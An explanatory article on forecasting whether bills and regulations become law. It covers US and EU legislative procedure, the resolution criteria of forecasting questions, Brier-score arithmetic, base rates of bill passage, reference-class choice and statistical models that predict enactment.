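# How well language model pipelines forecast regulatory and legislative outcomes

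## Laws and rules as forecasting questions

Legislative and regulatory forecasting means putting a probability on what a parliament, government or agency will do with a proposed law or rule. Good Judgment Open (2025), a website where members of the public make forecasts, posted a typical question on 28 November 2025, asking whether New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would become law before 7 February 2026. The bill would place safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. Both chambers of the New York legislature had approved it in June but had not yet sent it to the governor, whose deadline for acting starts only when she receives a bill. At one point the site's crowd forecast stood at 58.8 percent for yes, after rising almost 28 points in a day. The governor, Kathy Hochul, received the bill on 9 December and signed it on 19 December, according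 to the tracking service PolicyRisk. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, speculation about a veto continued until the day she signed.

Companies want forecasts about laws that would bind them so they can decide when to start preparing and whether to lobby. The bill sponsor's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), puts technology firms' lobbying spending in the millions. Investors also have an interest in these forecasts. In October 2026, traders on Polymarket, a market whose prices work as probabilities, gave the US Clarity Act, a bill on digital assets, a 5 percent chance of becoming law. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026) treated that price as a warning to anyone holding those assets in the hope of a legal framework. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*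 (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) points out that before a regulation or funding programme takes effect, policy analysts have to anticipate whether it will pass, whom it will affect, and who will gain or lose.

People have long forecast legislative and regulatory outcomes, with and without statistics. Language models are a newer option. They are programs that learn from a very large body of text and can then answer questions and write in ordinary language. A language model pipeline uses such a model, usually with search and several repeated runs, to turn a question into a probability.

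### Where a measure can fail

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual route of a federal bill. A member of the House or Senate introduces it, and the chamber refers it to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority in favour, so a forecaster can treat a scheduled markup as a sign that the bill probably has enough support to pass the committee.

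Party leaders then strongly influence whether the bill reaches the floor, and many bills that leave committee never do. The House handles most of the bills it takes up under a shortened procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires two thirds of the votes. In the Senate, a simple majority can approve a bill, but ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a bill with 55 supporters can fail without a final vote. The second chamber must then agree to identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature, except in certain cases where Congress has adjourned. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, and attempts seldom succeed. All of this has to happen within the two-year Congress in which the bill began.

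On 19 November 2026 the Senate approved the DEATH BETS Act, which would stop prediction markets from offering contracts on war, assassination or an individual's death. It was the first bill aimed at that industry to clear either chamber, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The House and the president still had to act, with about six weeks of that Congress left. When newspapers write that the Senate "passes" a bill, a reader or a pipeline can mistake this for enactment, the point at which the bill becomes law.

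Many bills do not follow the textbook order. One chamber can replace the whole text of a bill from the other, sometimes with a proposal on a different subject. A forecast that tracks only the bill number can therefore be wrong in either direction, because the bill may become law without the original proposal, or the proposal may become law as part of another bill.

Most European Union laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decide jointly. The European Commission proposes the text. Parliament takes a position first, by a simple majority of votes cast, and the Council accepts that position or adopts its own. In practice the two sides bargain in informal meetings with the Commission, called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must then formally approve any deal. According to the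 Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85 percent of laws passed this way are adopted at the end of the first reading or the start of the second. An adopted law is published in the Official Journal of the European Union and takes effect on the date it names or, if it names none, twenty days after publication.

Timing matters most when forecasting EU legislation. The European Parliament notes that neither it nor the Council faces a time limit at first reading. At second reading, each has three months, which it can extend by one. Parliament can reject a proposal outright, but a proposal can also stay in first reading for years without being formally rejected. Most "no" answers to a question such as "Will the EU adopt this by July?" will mean only that the proposal was still pending at the deadline.

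Agencies make rules under powers that a legislature has already given them. In the United States, an agency must generally publish a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The public then comments, the agency responds, and, for significant rules, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the result before the agency publishes a final rule. The agency can stop or stall at any of these points. Congress can still pass a resolution overturning a final rule, and courts can nullify it, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulation 101* points out. According to the Office of the United States Trade Representative, a court can strike down a rule or return it to the agency if the agency broke the procedural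 requirements or went against the law it cited as its authority.

Repealing a rule is slow, like issuing one, because an agency must generally use the same procedures for both. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) cites a 2015 Supreme Court decision for this requirement. A president's announcement that a rule is going away therefore only starts the process, and a forecaster with a six-month deadline should check whether the agency has published the notice yet.

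### What a forecasting question contains

A prediction such as "Congress will regulate AI soon" cannot be scored, because nobody can say when it has turned out false. Forecasters instead use questions with resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as yes, by what date and according to which source. A question is resolved once its outcome is known and on record from a named source.

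The answer to a forecasting question about legislation can depend heavily on its resolution criteria. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd-forecasting question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* covered federal AI law enacted before 1 January 2026. A yes required both chambers to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or Congress to override his veto. The bill also had to name AI or a recognisable AI technology explicitly and create binding requirements specific to AI, such as performance standards or prohibited uses. Executive orders, new agency rules under existing law, general privacy statutes, research funding and bare definitions of AI did not count. When RAND wrote the question, both chambers had already passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images that AI generates without the subject's consent. RAND's background note excluded the act because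 it addresses the publication of content and does not directly regulate AI systems. Someone who understood the politics but skipped the criteria could have counted the act and answered 99 percent. The last crowd forecast was 1 percent, and the question resolved no.

Resolving these questions still takes some judgement. RAND's staff reserved the right to settle unforeseen cases by the "spirit" of the criteria. Other question writers try to anticipate specific unusual cases. For example, Mantic's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* concerns a federal statute that would override California's 2025 AI safety law. It resolves to no if Congress enacts such a statute but a court order suspending it nationwide is in effect on the deadline.

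The forecast date is the day on which someone makes a forecast, or the day on which a test treats it as made. Only information published before that day may enter the forecast. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, write the task as

$$\hat{\pi} = \hat{P}(Z = 1 \mid I_t), \qquad t < \tau,$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes, $I_t$ is the information available strictly before the forecast date $t$, and $\tau$ is the date of resolution. For a RAISE Act forecast dated 28 November 2025, $I_t$ includes the approvals in June and excludes the bill's delivery to the governor on 9 December.

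Testing a language model's forecasts also depends on its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) explains why researchers find the cutoff useful. Testing human forecasters means collecting their predictions and waiting, sometimes for years, for the outcomes. A model with a mid-2025 cutoff can forecast the RAISE Act today, and a researcher can score the answer at once because the outcome is already known but came after the training data end. This method fails if the model can search the open internet, or if its real cutoff is later than its developer states, since the outcome then leaks into the test.

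### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. If $f_i$ is the probability given to question $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Take four bills:

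| Bill | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 (became law) | 0.0100 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 (failed) | 0.0400 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 (failed) | 0.0025 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 (became law) | 0.9025 |

The errors add up to 0.955, so the score, which is their average over the four bills, is 0.239. This forecaster leaned the right way on three of the four bills but scored only slightly better than someone who gave every bill a probability of 0.5. Bill D accounts for about 94 percent of the total error. If it had failed, as bill C did, the score would have been 0.014.

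This score does not show that the forecaster was bad, since a bill with a true chance of 5 percent becomes law one time in twenty. If all four probabilities had been exactly right, the expected score would have been about 0.086, and one unlikely event raised the actual score far above that. Many tests on legislation use small samples, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows with simulations that the score varies by chance, so in a small sample even perfect probabilities can score well above their expected value.

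The Brier score has a property that makes it hard to cheat. Suppose the true chance of enactment is $p$ and the forecaster reports $f$. The expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2 ,$$

which is lowest when $f = p$. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper: a forecaster does best by reporting the honest probability. The first term, $p(1-p)$, is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove.

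That term also explains why scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. According to *PredictaBoard* (2025), a forecaster who gives every case the same probability, the share $q$ of cases that succeed, scores $q(1-q)$ in a large sample. If half of all bills succeed, the score is 0.25. If one in twenty succeeds, the score is 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular bill. A Brier score on legislation is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened.

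Some published scores use a different scale. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all possible answers and runs from 0 to 2. This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so the four bills above would score 0.478.

Squared probabilities mean little to most readers. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, therefore proposed the Brier Index:

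$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right).$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50 percent scores 50. The index for the four bills is about 51, since $\sqrt{0.239} \approx 0.489$. The index is not the percentage of correct answers. Someone who says 51 percent for every event that happens and 49 percent for every event that does not is on the right side every time but still scores 51.

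The index has the same problem with rare events. If one bill in twenty succeeds, a forecaster who gives every bill a 5 percent chance has an index of about 78. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, score 70.6 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that mixes many kinds of question and adjusts for their difficulty. The higher index does not mean that the constant forecast is more skilful.

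A subtler flaw is that taking the square root means the index is no longer strictly proper. Kučinskas and his co-authors missed this at first and corrected it in March 2026 after readers pointed it out. On a single question the index depends only on the absolute error, so a forecaster who believes that a bill has a 5 percent chance would do best to report zero. The distortion shrinks quickly as questions accumulate. In their example of ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70 percent, the best report is already very close to 70 percent. But bills before the same Congress are hardly independent, because they share a majority and a calendar. When a test is small, it is safer to rank forecasters by the Brier score.

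The Brier score combines two separate qualities, which *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* calls calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about one in twenty of the bills that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 5 percent become law. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster who gives every bill the base rate is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one bill from another, so the forecasts are useless to a company deciding which of forty bills to read.

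Many studies of legislation report only a yes or no for each bill, not a probability, so the natural measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy is badly misleading when few bills pass. Suppose five of 100 bills become law. A forecaster who says no to every bill is 95 percent accurate. A second forecaster who marks ten bills as likely to pass, including four of the five that do, is only 93 percent accurate, but the second forecast is more useful to anyone who cares about the outcome.

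Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a forecaster classifies correctly, so chance is 0.5. The forecaster who always says no gets none of the successes and all of the failures, for a score of 0.5. The second gets 4 of 5 successes and 89 of 95 failures, for a score of about 0.87. Le and colleagues use this measure for what they call passage, and they compare the results with a baseline that uses only a bill's jurisdiction, because enactment rates differ so much between governments. Balanced accuracy treats forecasts of 51 percent and 99 percent alike. It can also be high when most of the bills marked as successes fail, as six of the second forecaster's ten did.

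### Kinds of outcome

"What will happen to this bill?" covers several questions, and the RAISE Act had a different answer to each.

Enactment is the simplest outcome to ask about, because an official record settles it. The vote count is a separate question, since a bill can pass a chamber easily and still not become law. The New York Senate approved the RAISE Act by 58 to 1 on 12 June 2025, according to PolicyRisk's timeline. Half a year later, the crowd on Good Judgment Open at one point gave the bill only about a 31 percent chance of becoming law, because the decision now rested with the governor. Forecasting a vote count also requires either a range of possible counts, which calls for other scoring rules, or a yes-or-no question such as "will at least 50 senators vote yes?"

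A single law can also have several relevant dates. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but its effective date was less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's note to clients from that month, reported only that the date appeared to be 1 January 2027.

Whether a bill will become law and what that law will contain are separate forecasting questions. New York Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act only after legislators accepted what City & State New York (2025) described as a complete rewrite, built on California's law with a handful of changes to strengthen it. Those revisions were not yet in the text she signed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A forecast that the bill would be enacted would have been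 correct, but a company that had prepared for the June 2025 version would have prepared for the wrong law. In Congress, the House approved a budget bill in May 2025 that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July, and the bill became law without it on 4 July.

Who gains and who loses from a law is the hardest outcome to resolve, because no official record contains it. Earlier work on predicting policy has mostly forecast enactment and recorded votes, or asked readers how plausible a scenario seemed. Le and colleagues instead score forecasts of both enactment and the benefit or harm to affected groups, and keep the two separate because the labels differ in certainty. For enactment, they use the bill's official status. For effects, two annotators judged the same 90 pairings of an organisation with a policy as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain,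 and agreed on 72 percent of them. Where both saw either a benefit or a harm, they agreed on which it was 95 percent of the time, so most of their disagreement was over whether a policy had a clear effect on the organisation.

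## How often bills and proposed rules succeed

Most bills fail, so a forecaster who knows only that a bill has been introduced in Congress should start with a low probability. The usual starting point is the base rate, the share of past cases that succeeded, and those past cases are called the reference class. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) uses every bill introduced in the US House and Senate between 2001 and 2015 as its reference class. Of those 68,863 bills, 2,513 became law, a base rate of 3.6 percent.

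### Congress, stage by stage

The rate has fallen since then. Members of the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) introduced 16,202 bills, the sum of the 2023 figures in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and the 2024 figures in its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers* lists 274 public laws for the same Congress. A few of them began as joint resolutions, a separate form of legislation that Nay left out, so roughly 270 bills, or 1.7 percent, became law.

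The chance of enactment rises steeply as a bill moves forward:

| Stage reached in the 118th Congress | Bills | Share of all bills | Share of these that became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 16,202 | 100% | 1.7% |
| Sent to the floor by a committee of its own chamber | 1,378 | 8.5% | at most 20% |
| Approved by its own chamber | 935 | 5.8% | about 29% |
| Approved by both chambers | 273 | 1.7% | nearly all |

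The second row gives only an upper limit because some bills skip the committee stage. In 2023, for example, a bill to declassify intelligence on the origin of COVID-19 became law without a committee report. More than nine bills in ten never leave committee. After the committee stage, the other chamber is the main obstacle. The Senate approved 27 percent of the bills that the House sent it, and the House approved 35 percent of those the Senate sent it.

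Laws also bunch at the end of a Congress. The 118th produced 34 laws in its first year and 240 in its second, and the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* for the first half of 2024 counts only 31 of those 240. About three quarters of that Congress's laws therefore came in its last six months. At most 0.6 percent of the 10,458 bills introduced in 2023 had become law by 30 June 2024, so a question with a midsummer deadline needed a much lower starting probability than one that ran to the end of the Congress. The National Archives' *118th Congress* also shows that the president signed at least four laws between 4 and 6 January 2025, after the session closed on 3 January. One was the Social Security Fairness Act, so a question that required its enactment by the last day of the session would have resolved no.

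The current Congress, the 119th, is following a similar pattern. It had produced 149 laws by 23 November 2026, 72 in the first session (National Archives, *119th Congress*) and 77 in the second (National Archives, *Public Laws*). The president signed 47 of them after 1 September. Twenty-five of the 149 are joint resolutions, which leaves 124 bills. Members introduced about 10,500 bills in 2025, judging by bill numbers in the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026) for 6 January, and another 5,069 in 2026 up to the end of August (Congressional Record, *Résumé of Congressional Activity*, 2026). The rate so far is about 0.8 percent, but it is too early to compare this with the 118th's 1.7 percent because the 119th's final weeks are still to come.

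Joint resolutions have succeeded much more often than bills. Members introduced 230 up to November 2025, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2025), and 191 more between January and August 2026. Twenty-five became law, a success rate of just under 6 percent. Of those, 23 overturned agency rules, which Congress can do through a fast procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote hurdle. A forecaster asked whether Congress will undo a rule should first find out which kind of measure the rule's opponents are using.

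Published success rates for the same Congress can differ by a factor of two, depending on what is counted as a success. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking company BillTrack50, reports that 636 of 19,316 measures "passed" in the 118th Congress, or 3.3 percent. The *US Congress Legislature* page of LegiScan, another tracking service, lists 275 of 19,315 as completed, or 1.4 percent. Both totals include resolutions, most of which never become law. Rogers compares his 636 with 742 for the 117th Congress and 344 for the 116th, and attributes part of the dip in the 116th to the pandemic. But 344 is the number of public laws the National Archives lists for the 116th Congress. By that measure the 117th had 362 and the 118th had 274, so most of the dip comes from a change in what he counted.

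Counts of enacted bills also miss proposals that become law inside other bills. The defence authorisation act that the president signed in December 2025 takes up 1,259 of the 2,008 pages of law from that session. A bill whose text was included in that act still counts as a failure in the base rate unless it was also enacted separately.

### States, the European Union and agencies

State legislatures enact a much larger share of their bills than Congress does, but published figures vary widely. OBrien (2024), also at BillTrack50, says that 85 percent of state bills fail each session, so 15 percent succeed. The average is about 20 percent in LexisNexis' *Why State Legislative Passage Rates Vary* (2020) and 25.84 percent in Quorum's *State Legislatures Versus Congress*, while *Predicting Legislative Floor Action* puts the share above 30 percent. OBrien excludes resolutions, which may explain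 part of the gap. Averaging the 50 states' rates also gives a different result from pooling all their bills, because pooling gives more weight to the busiest legislatures. Quorum's figure is somewhat suspect because the company puts Congress's rate at 5.5 percent over a decade, well above both Nay's rate and the recent official counts.

Bill passage rates range from under 5 percent to over 60 percent by state, according to LexisNexis, so the rate in a bill's own state matters more than the national average. Party control explains some of the variation. *Describing the Data* reports that about a quarter of bills pass in legislatures where one party controls both chambers, compared with about 10 percent where control is split.

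Success rates for bills on a new subject such as AI are also hard to estimate because many of the bills are still pending. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* tracked 386 bills across all 50 states up to 20 October 2025, and some were still active on that date. Counting pending bills as failures makes the rate too low. Dropping them usually makes it too high, because a success is known as soon as the governor signs the bill, while most failures are certain only when the session ends.

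Most European Union proposals eventually become law, though some take years. The Commission drafts each proposal and settles its internal disagreements before publishing it, so a proposal starts much further along than an American bill. According to the Council, more than 85 percent of the laws that pass are adopted by the start of the second reading. That figure is not an adoption rate, because it leaves out proposals that never become law.

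For US agency rules, the share of proposals that become final is hard to establish. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 17,198 proposed rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. It reports that 16,632 dockets, the files agencies keep for each rulemaking, contain both a proposal and a final rule, but elsewhere it gives that number as 6,954. Dividing these counts by the number of proposals would give success rates of 97 and 40 percent, and since recent proposals are still pending, neither is a usable base rate. In past administrations, agencies generally completed more rules in the last quarter of a presidency, and some withdrew more proposals after Congress changed hands than after a new president took office.

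Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, split rules into single commands, such as "the operator must inspect the equipment", and compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions. In recognisable form, 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 survived in modified form, and the final rules added about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposal. The survival rate was 57 percent at the Treasury and 19 percent at the Interior Department.

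Spangher and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across 6,954 dockets and found a higher survival rate, with 57 percent of proposed provisions surviving, 49 percent unchanged and 8 percent modified. The matching method probably explains much of the difference. Leahey compares sentence structure, so an obligation that an agency rewrites heavily counts as lost, while Spangher and colleagues used language models to judge whether two provisions match. Their method should better capture what a company cares about, whether the duty still exists, although Leahey points out that a reworded duty can have a different legal effect. On either count, a forecast that an agency will finalise a rule is a poor guide to which of its requirements will bind anyone. The chance that a newly proposed requirement will take effect is also lower than 57 percent, because both studies leave out rules that the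 agency never finalised. If an agency finalised 80 percent of its proposals, the chance would be about 46 percent on the higher survival rate and 26 percent on Leahey's.

### What rarity does to a score

If 2.5 percent of bills become law, a forecaster who gives every bill a 2.5 percent chance has a Brier score of 0.025 × 0.975, or about 0.024. That rate is between those of the 118th Congress and Nay's period. One of Nay's models, which read only bill titles, scored 0.049, worse than the 0.035 of a baseline that gives each bill the past enactment rate of its chamber.

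The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts, one of which comes from the base rate alone. Group the forecasts by the probability given, so that group $k$ holds $n_k$ forecasts of $f_k$, and let $\bar{o}_k$ be the share of events that happened in that group and $\bar{o}$ the share overall. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

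Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination, so higher is better. The term does not refer to how a question resolves. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

Suppose 25 of 1,000 bills become law. One forecaster gives every bill a 2.5 percent chance. A second gives 50 of the bills a 30 percent chance and the rest 1 percent. Fifteen of those 50 become law, along with ten of the others. A third forecaster picks the same 50 bills but gives each a 60 percent chance.

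| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% for every bill | 0 | 0 | 0.0244 | 0.0244 |
| 30% for 50 bills, 1% for the rest | 0.0000 | 0.0040 | 0.0244 | 0.0204 |
| 60% for 50 bills, 1% for the rest | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.0244 | 0.0249 |

The second forecaster usefully finds 15 of the 25 future laws in a list of only 50 bills, but its score is just 0.004 better than the constant forecast's. The third finds the same bills but scores worse than the constant forecast because it is overconfident. A score of about 0.02 doesn't distinguish these cases on its own. It helps to report the Brier skill score, which is the improvement over the constant forecast divided by the constant forecast's score. This skill score is 16 percent for the second forecaster and slightly negative for the third.

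The Brier score also barely penalizes an outdated base rate. Forecasting Nay's 3.6 percent for every bill in the 118th Congress, more than double the true rate, would have scored about 0.0168, compared with 0.0164 for the true rate. But for a company following hundreds of bills, that error would more than double the number it expected to become law.

Small samples make this worse. If each bill has a 2.5 percent chance of becoming law, the chance that none of 100 independent bills does is about 8 percent. In such a test, a forecaster who gave every bill a zero probability would have a perfect score.

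### Choosing a reference class

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far evidence should move a forecast from the base rate. Suppose that 25 of 1,000 bills are enacted, a base rate of 2.5 percent, and that the committee chair publicly supports 20 of the 25 successful bills and 78 of the 975 failures. Support is then ten times as common among bills that succeed as among bills that fail, so learning of the chair's support multiplies the odds of enactment by ten, from 1:39 to 10:39. That is a probability of about 20 percent, or 20 of the 98 supported bills.

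Even with strong evidence in its favor, the bill is more likely to fail than to succeed. A second signal of the same strength would raise its probability of success to about 72 percent only if it were independent of the first. A hearing that the same chair schedules for the same reason provides almost no additional evidence.

Narrowing the reference class has the same effect as updating on evidence. In the 118th Congress, approval by a bill's own chamber was about 24 times as common among bills that became law as among those that did not. Starting from the 1.7 percent rate for all bills and multiplying the odds by 24 gives 29 percent, the rate in the third row of the table of stages. A forecaster can start with all bills and update on the approval, or start with bills that their own chamber has approved, but doing both counts the approval twice.

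Choosing a reference class is harder when none fits well, as with an amendment that delays an AI law. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, for example, postpones some duties under the AI Act. The base rate for all bills is 1.7 percent in Congress and perhaps 15 to 30 percent in the American states, but most of those bills come from individual members with no majority behind them, so neither group resembles the omnibus.

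Proposals from a government or the Commission resemble the one being forecast more closely. Governments that control a majority rarely put forward a bill they expect to lose, so a forecaster might reasonably start at 80 percent. The forecaster could also look only at earlier "simplification" packages, which amend several existing laws at once to reduce what companies have to do. These are closest in subject, but there are few of them. If four such packages had reached a decision and all had succeeded, a standard correction for small samples, which adds one success and one failure, would give 5 out of 6, or 83 percent. But four successes out of four are also compatible, at the usual 5 percent level, with a true rate as low as 47 percent. The four would also exclude any packages still stuck in negotiation.

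A delaying amendment also has a deadline, which none of these classes captures. If it doesn't pass by then, the original duties take effect. Congress behaves differently when existing law is about to expire. According to the National Archives, the president signed an extension of foreign surveillance powers on 18 April 2026 that lasted only until 30 April, then signed another on 30 April. Bills to prevent a lapse may therefore be a better guide to the timing of a delaying amendment than other AI bills are.

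Estimates for this one amendment range from under 2 percent to over 80 percent depending on the reference class, so a forecaster could defend almost any number by choosing the class afterwards. The best protection is to choose the class before looking at the details of the case, preferably one defined by who proposed the measure and how far it has advanced rather than by its subject. Subject matters less because a bill's chances depend mainly on whether a majority wants it. The forecaster must then multiply the chance of eventual adoption by the chance that adoption, if it happens, comes before the deadline. If those chances are 80 percent and 50 percent, the forecast is 40 percent.

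### Why forecasting platforms see more successes

On forecasting platforms and prediction markets, 25 to 30 percent of questions often resolve yes, far more than the share of bills that become law. Question writers have little reason to ask about a bill that has sat in committee since the week it was introduced. They pick measures that are in the news, and a bill usually makes the news because it has advanced. Good Judgment Open, for instance, posted its RAISE Act question after both chambers had approved the bill. Markets also need traders who disagree, and few people want to trade on an outcome that everyone puts at 1 percent. If a platform asked only about federal bills that had passed one chamber, about 29 percent would become law, even if the bills were chosen at random from that group.

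Research datasets are selective in much the same way. In Le and colleagues' test set of AI legislation, 38 of 99 bills became law, and a rule based only on whether a bill was federal had a balanced accuracy of 0.86.

Whether a Brier score is good depends on how often the selected questions resolve yes. If 28 percent do, always forecasting 28 percent scores 0.20, and a forecaster who scores 0.12 has cut that error by 40 percent. On a random sample of bills with a 2.5 percent success rate, a score of 0.12 would be about five times worse than always forecasting 2.5 percent.

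A system tuned on platform questions can overestimate bills' chances when it is run on every bill in a legislature. It may have learned a starting rate of about 28 percent, the share of platform questions that resolve yes. From that rate, a forecast of 50 percent implies that the evidence is about 2.6 times as common among bills that succeed as among bills that fail. From a starting rate of 2.5 percent, the same evidence supports a forecast of only about 6 percent. This correction is right only if the evidence does not already include whatever brought questions onto the platform. For a bill that has just cleared the House, the platform's higher starting rate may be roughly correct.

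## Statistical models of bill passage

Statistical models of bill passage use thousands of past bills to learn which features distinguish those that passed, then estimate a probability for each new bill, whereas a base rate assigns the same probability to every bill in its reference class. The models don't need news coverage or expert opinion about a bill, so one model can score every bill before a legislature with little effort.

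### Sponsors, committees and words

Committees stop most bills, and Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, tried to predict which ones get through. They collected 51,762 bills introduced in the US House between 1993 and 2011, of which committees sent 13 percent on to the full chamber. Their model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature a bill has and turns the total into a probability:

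$$P(\text{survives} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot f(x)}},$$

where $f(x)$ lists the features of bill $x$ and $w$ holds their weights. The first version ignored the text. It used the sponsor's identity, party and state, the month and year of introduction, and whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party, sat on the committee that received the bill, or chaired it. Belonging to the majority party had the largest effect.

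Whether a bill's sponsor belongs to the majority party also matters when control of a chamber changes. In the 109th Congress, under a Republican majority, 16.9 percent of Republicans' bills and 5.1 percent of Democrats' bills survived committee. Democrats took over the House in 2007, and in the 110th Congress the rates were 8.5 percent for Republicans and 18.0 percent for Democrats. A model that had learned to favor majority sponsors would have kept working after the change, unlike one that had learned to favor Republicans. Yano and colleagues trained their full model on seven Congresses, six of them run by Republicans, and it still cut the error on the 110th by about a quarter compared with always predicting that a bill would die in committee. The improvement was the same on the 109th, when control had not changed.

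Adding the committee's identity made the predictions worse, even though the Appropriations Committee recommended about half of its bills and the Ways and Means Committee only 7 percent. The researchers suspected that such patterns do not hold from one Congress to the next.

They then added the text in several ways. One was to estimate how committee members would vote on a bill from their recorded votes on bills with similar wording. Another simply noted which words appeared in the title and body. All the models below trained on the 103rd to 110th Congresses and predicted the 6,571 bills of the 111th, of which 828 survived committee:

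| Model | Error | Survivors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "dies" | 12.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Sponsor, committee and timing | 11.8% | 119 | 69 |
| The same, plus the chair's estimated vote | 10.8% | 232 | 111 |
| The same as the second row, plus words | 9.8% | 287 | 106 |
| Everything | 9.6% | 314 | 120 |

Estimating the chair's vote alone worked slightly better than estimating the whole committee's, consistent with the chair's power to decide which bills get a hearing. The full model still missed 62 percent of the bills that survived.

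The words "designate" and "located" in a bill's title predicted survival, because bills with these words usually name a post office. "Internal revenue" predicted failure, partly because committees fold many tax proposals into larger bills. Nay found that taxation was also one of the two subjects that most lowered a bill's chances of enactment. More training data would not teach such a model about proposals that become law inside other bills, because the data record outcomes by bill number. Correcting this requires tracing text from one bill to another.

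Nay uses some of the same predictors and adds the number of cosponsors, the sponsor's years in Congress, and the bill's subject and length. More cosponsors and a longer-serving sponsor both raised a bill's predicted chances. House bills became law more often than Senate bills (4.3 percent against 2.5 percent), but starting in the House lowered a bill's predicted chances once the model accounted for the other features. These effects may not be causal, so gaining cosponsors or changing a bill's wording would not necessarily improve its chances.

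### Forecasting enactment in Congress

Nay's study is the most thorough published test of a model that forecasts enactment. He trained models on earlier Congresses, predicted whether each bill in the next one would be enacted, then moved forward one Congress and repeated the process. The tests covered 68,863 bills from the 107th Congress (2001 to 2003) through the 113th (2013 to 2015).

The text model relies on word vectors, lists of numbers that a small neural network assigns to words so that words used in similar surroundings get similar numbers. Nay trained one set on bills that had become law and another on bills that had failed. Each can then estimate how typical a new sentence $s$ is of its own group, and Bayes' rule turns the two estimates into a probability:

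$$P(\text{law} \mid s) = \frac{\pi\, p(s \mid \text{law})}{\pi\, p(s \mid \text{law}) + (1-\pi)\, p(s \mid \text{failed})}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of bills from the same chamber that became law in earlier Congresses. If $\pi$ is 4 percent and a sentence is five times as typical of laws as of failed bills, the estimated chance of enactment based on that sentence is about 17 percent. The bill's forecast is the average of these estimates over all its sentences.

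The context model uses a bill's sponsor, committee, timing and subject, but not its text. It is an ensemble of a regression and two methods that each build many decision trees. Another regression, fitted to the training data, sets the weight of each model. For the combined model, Nay added the forecasts from the text and the title as two more predictors.

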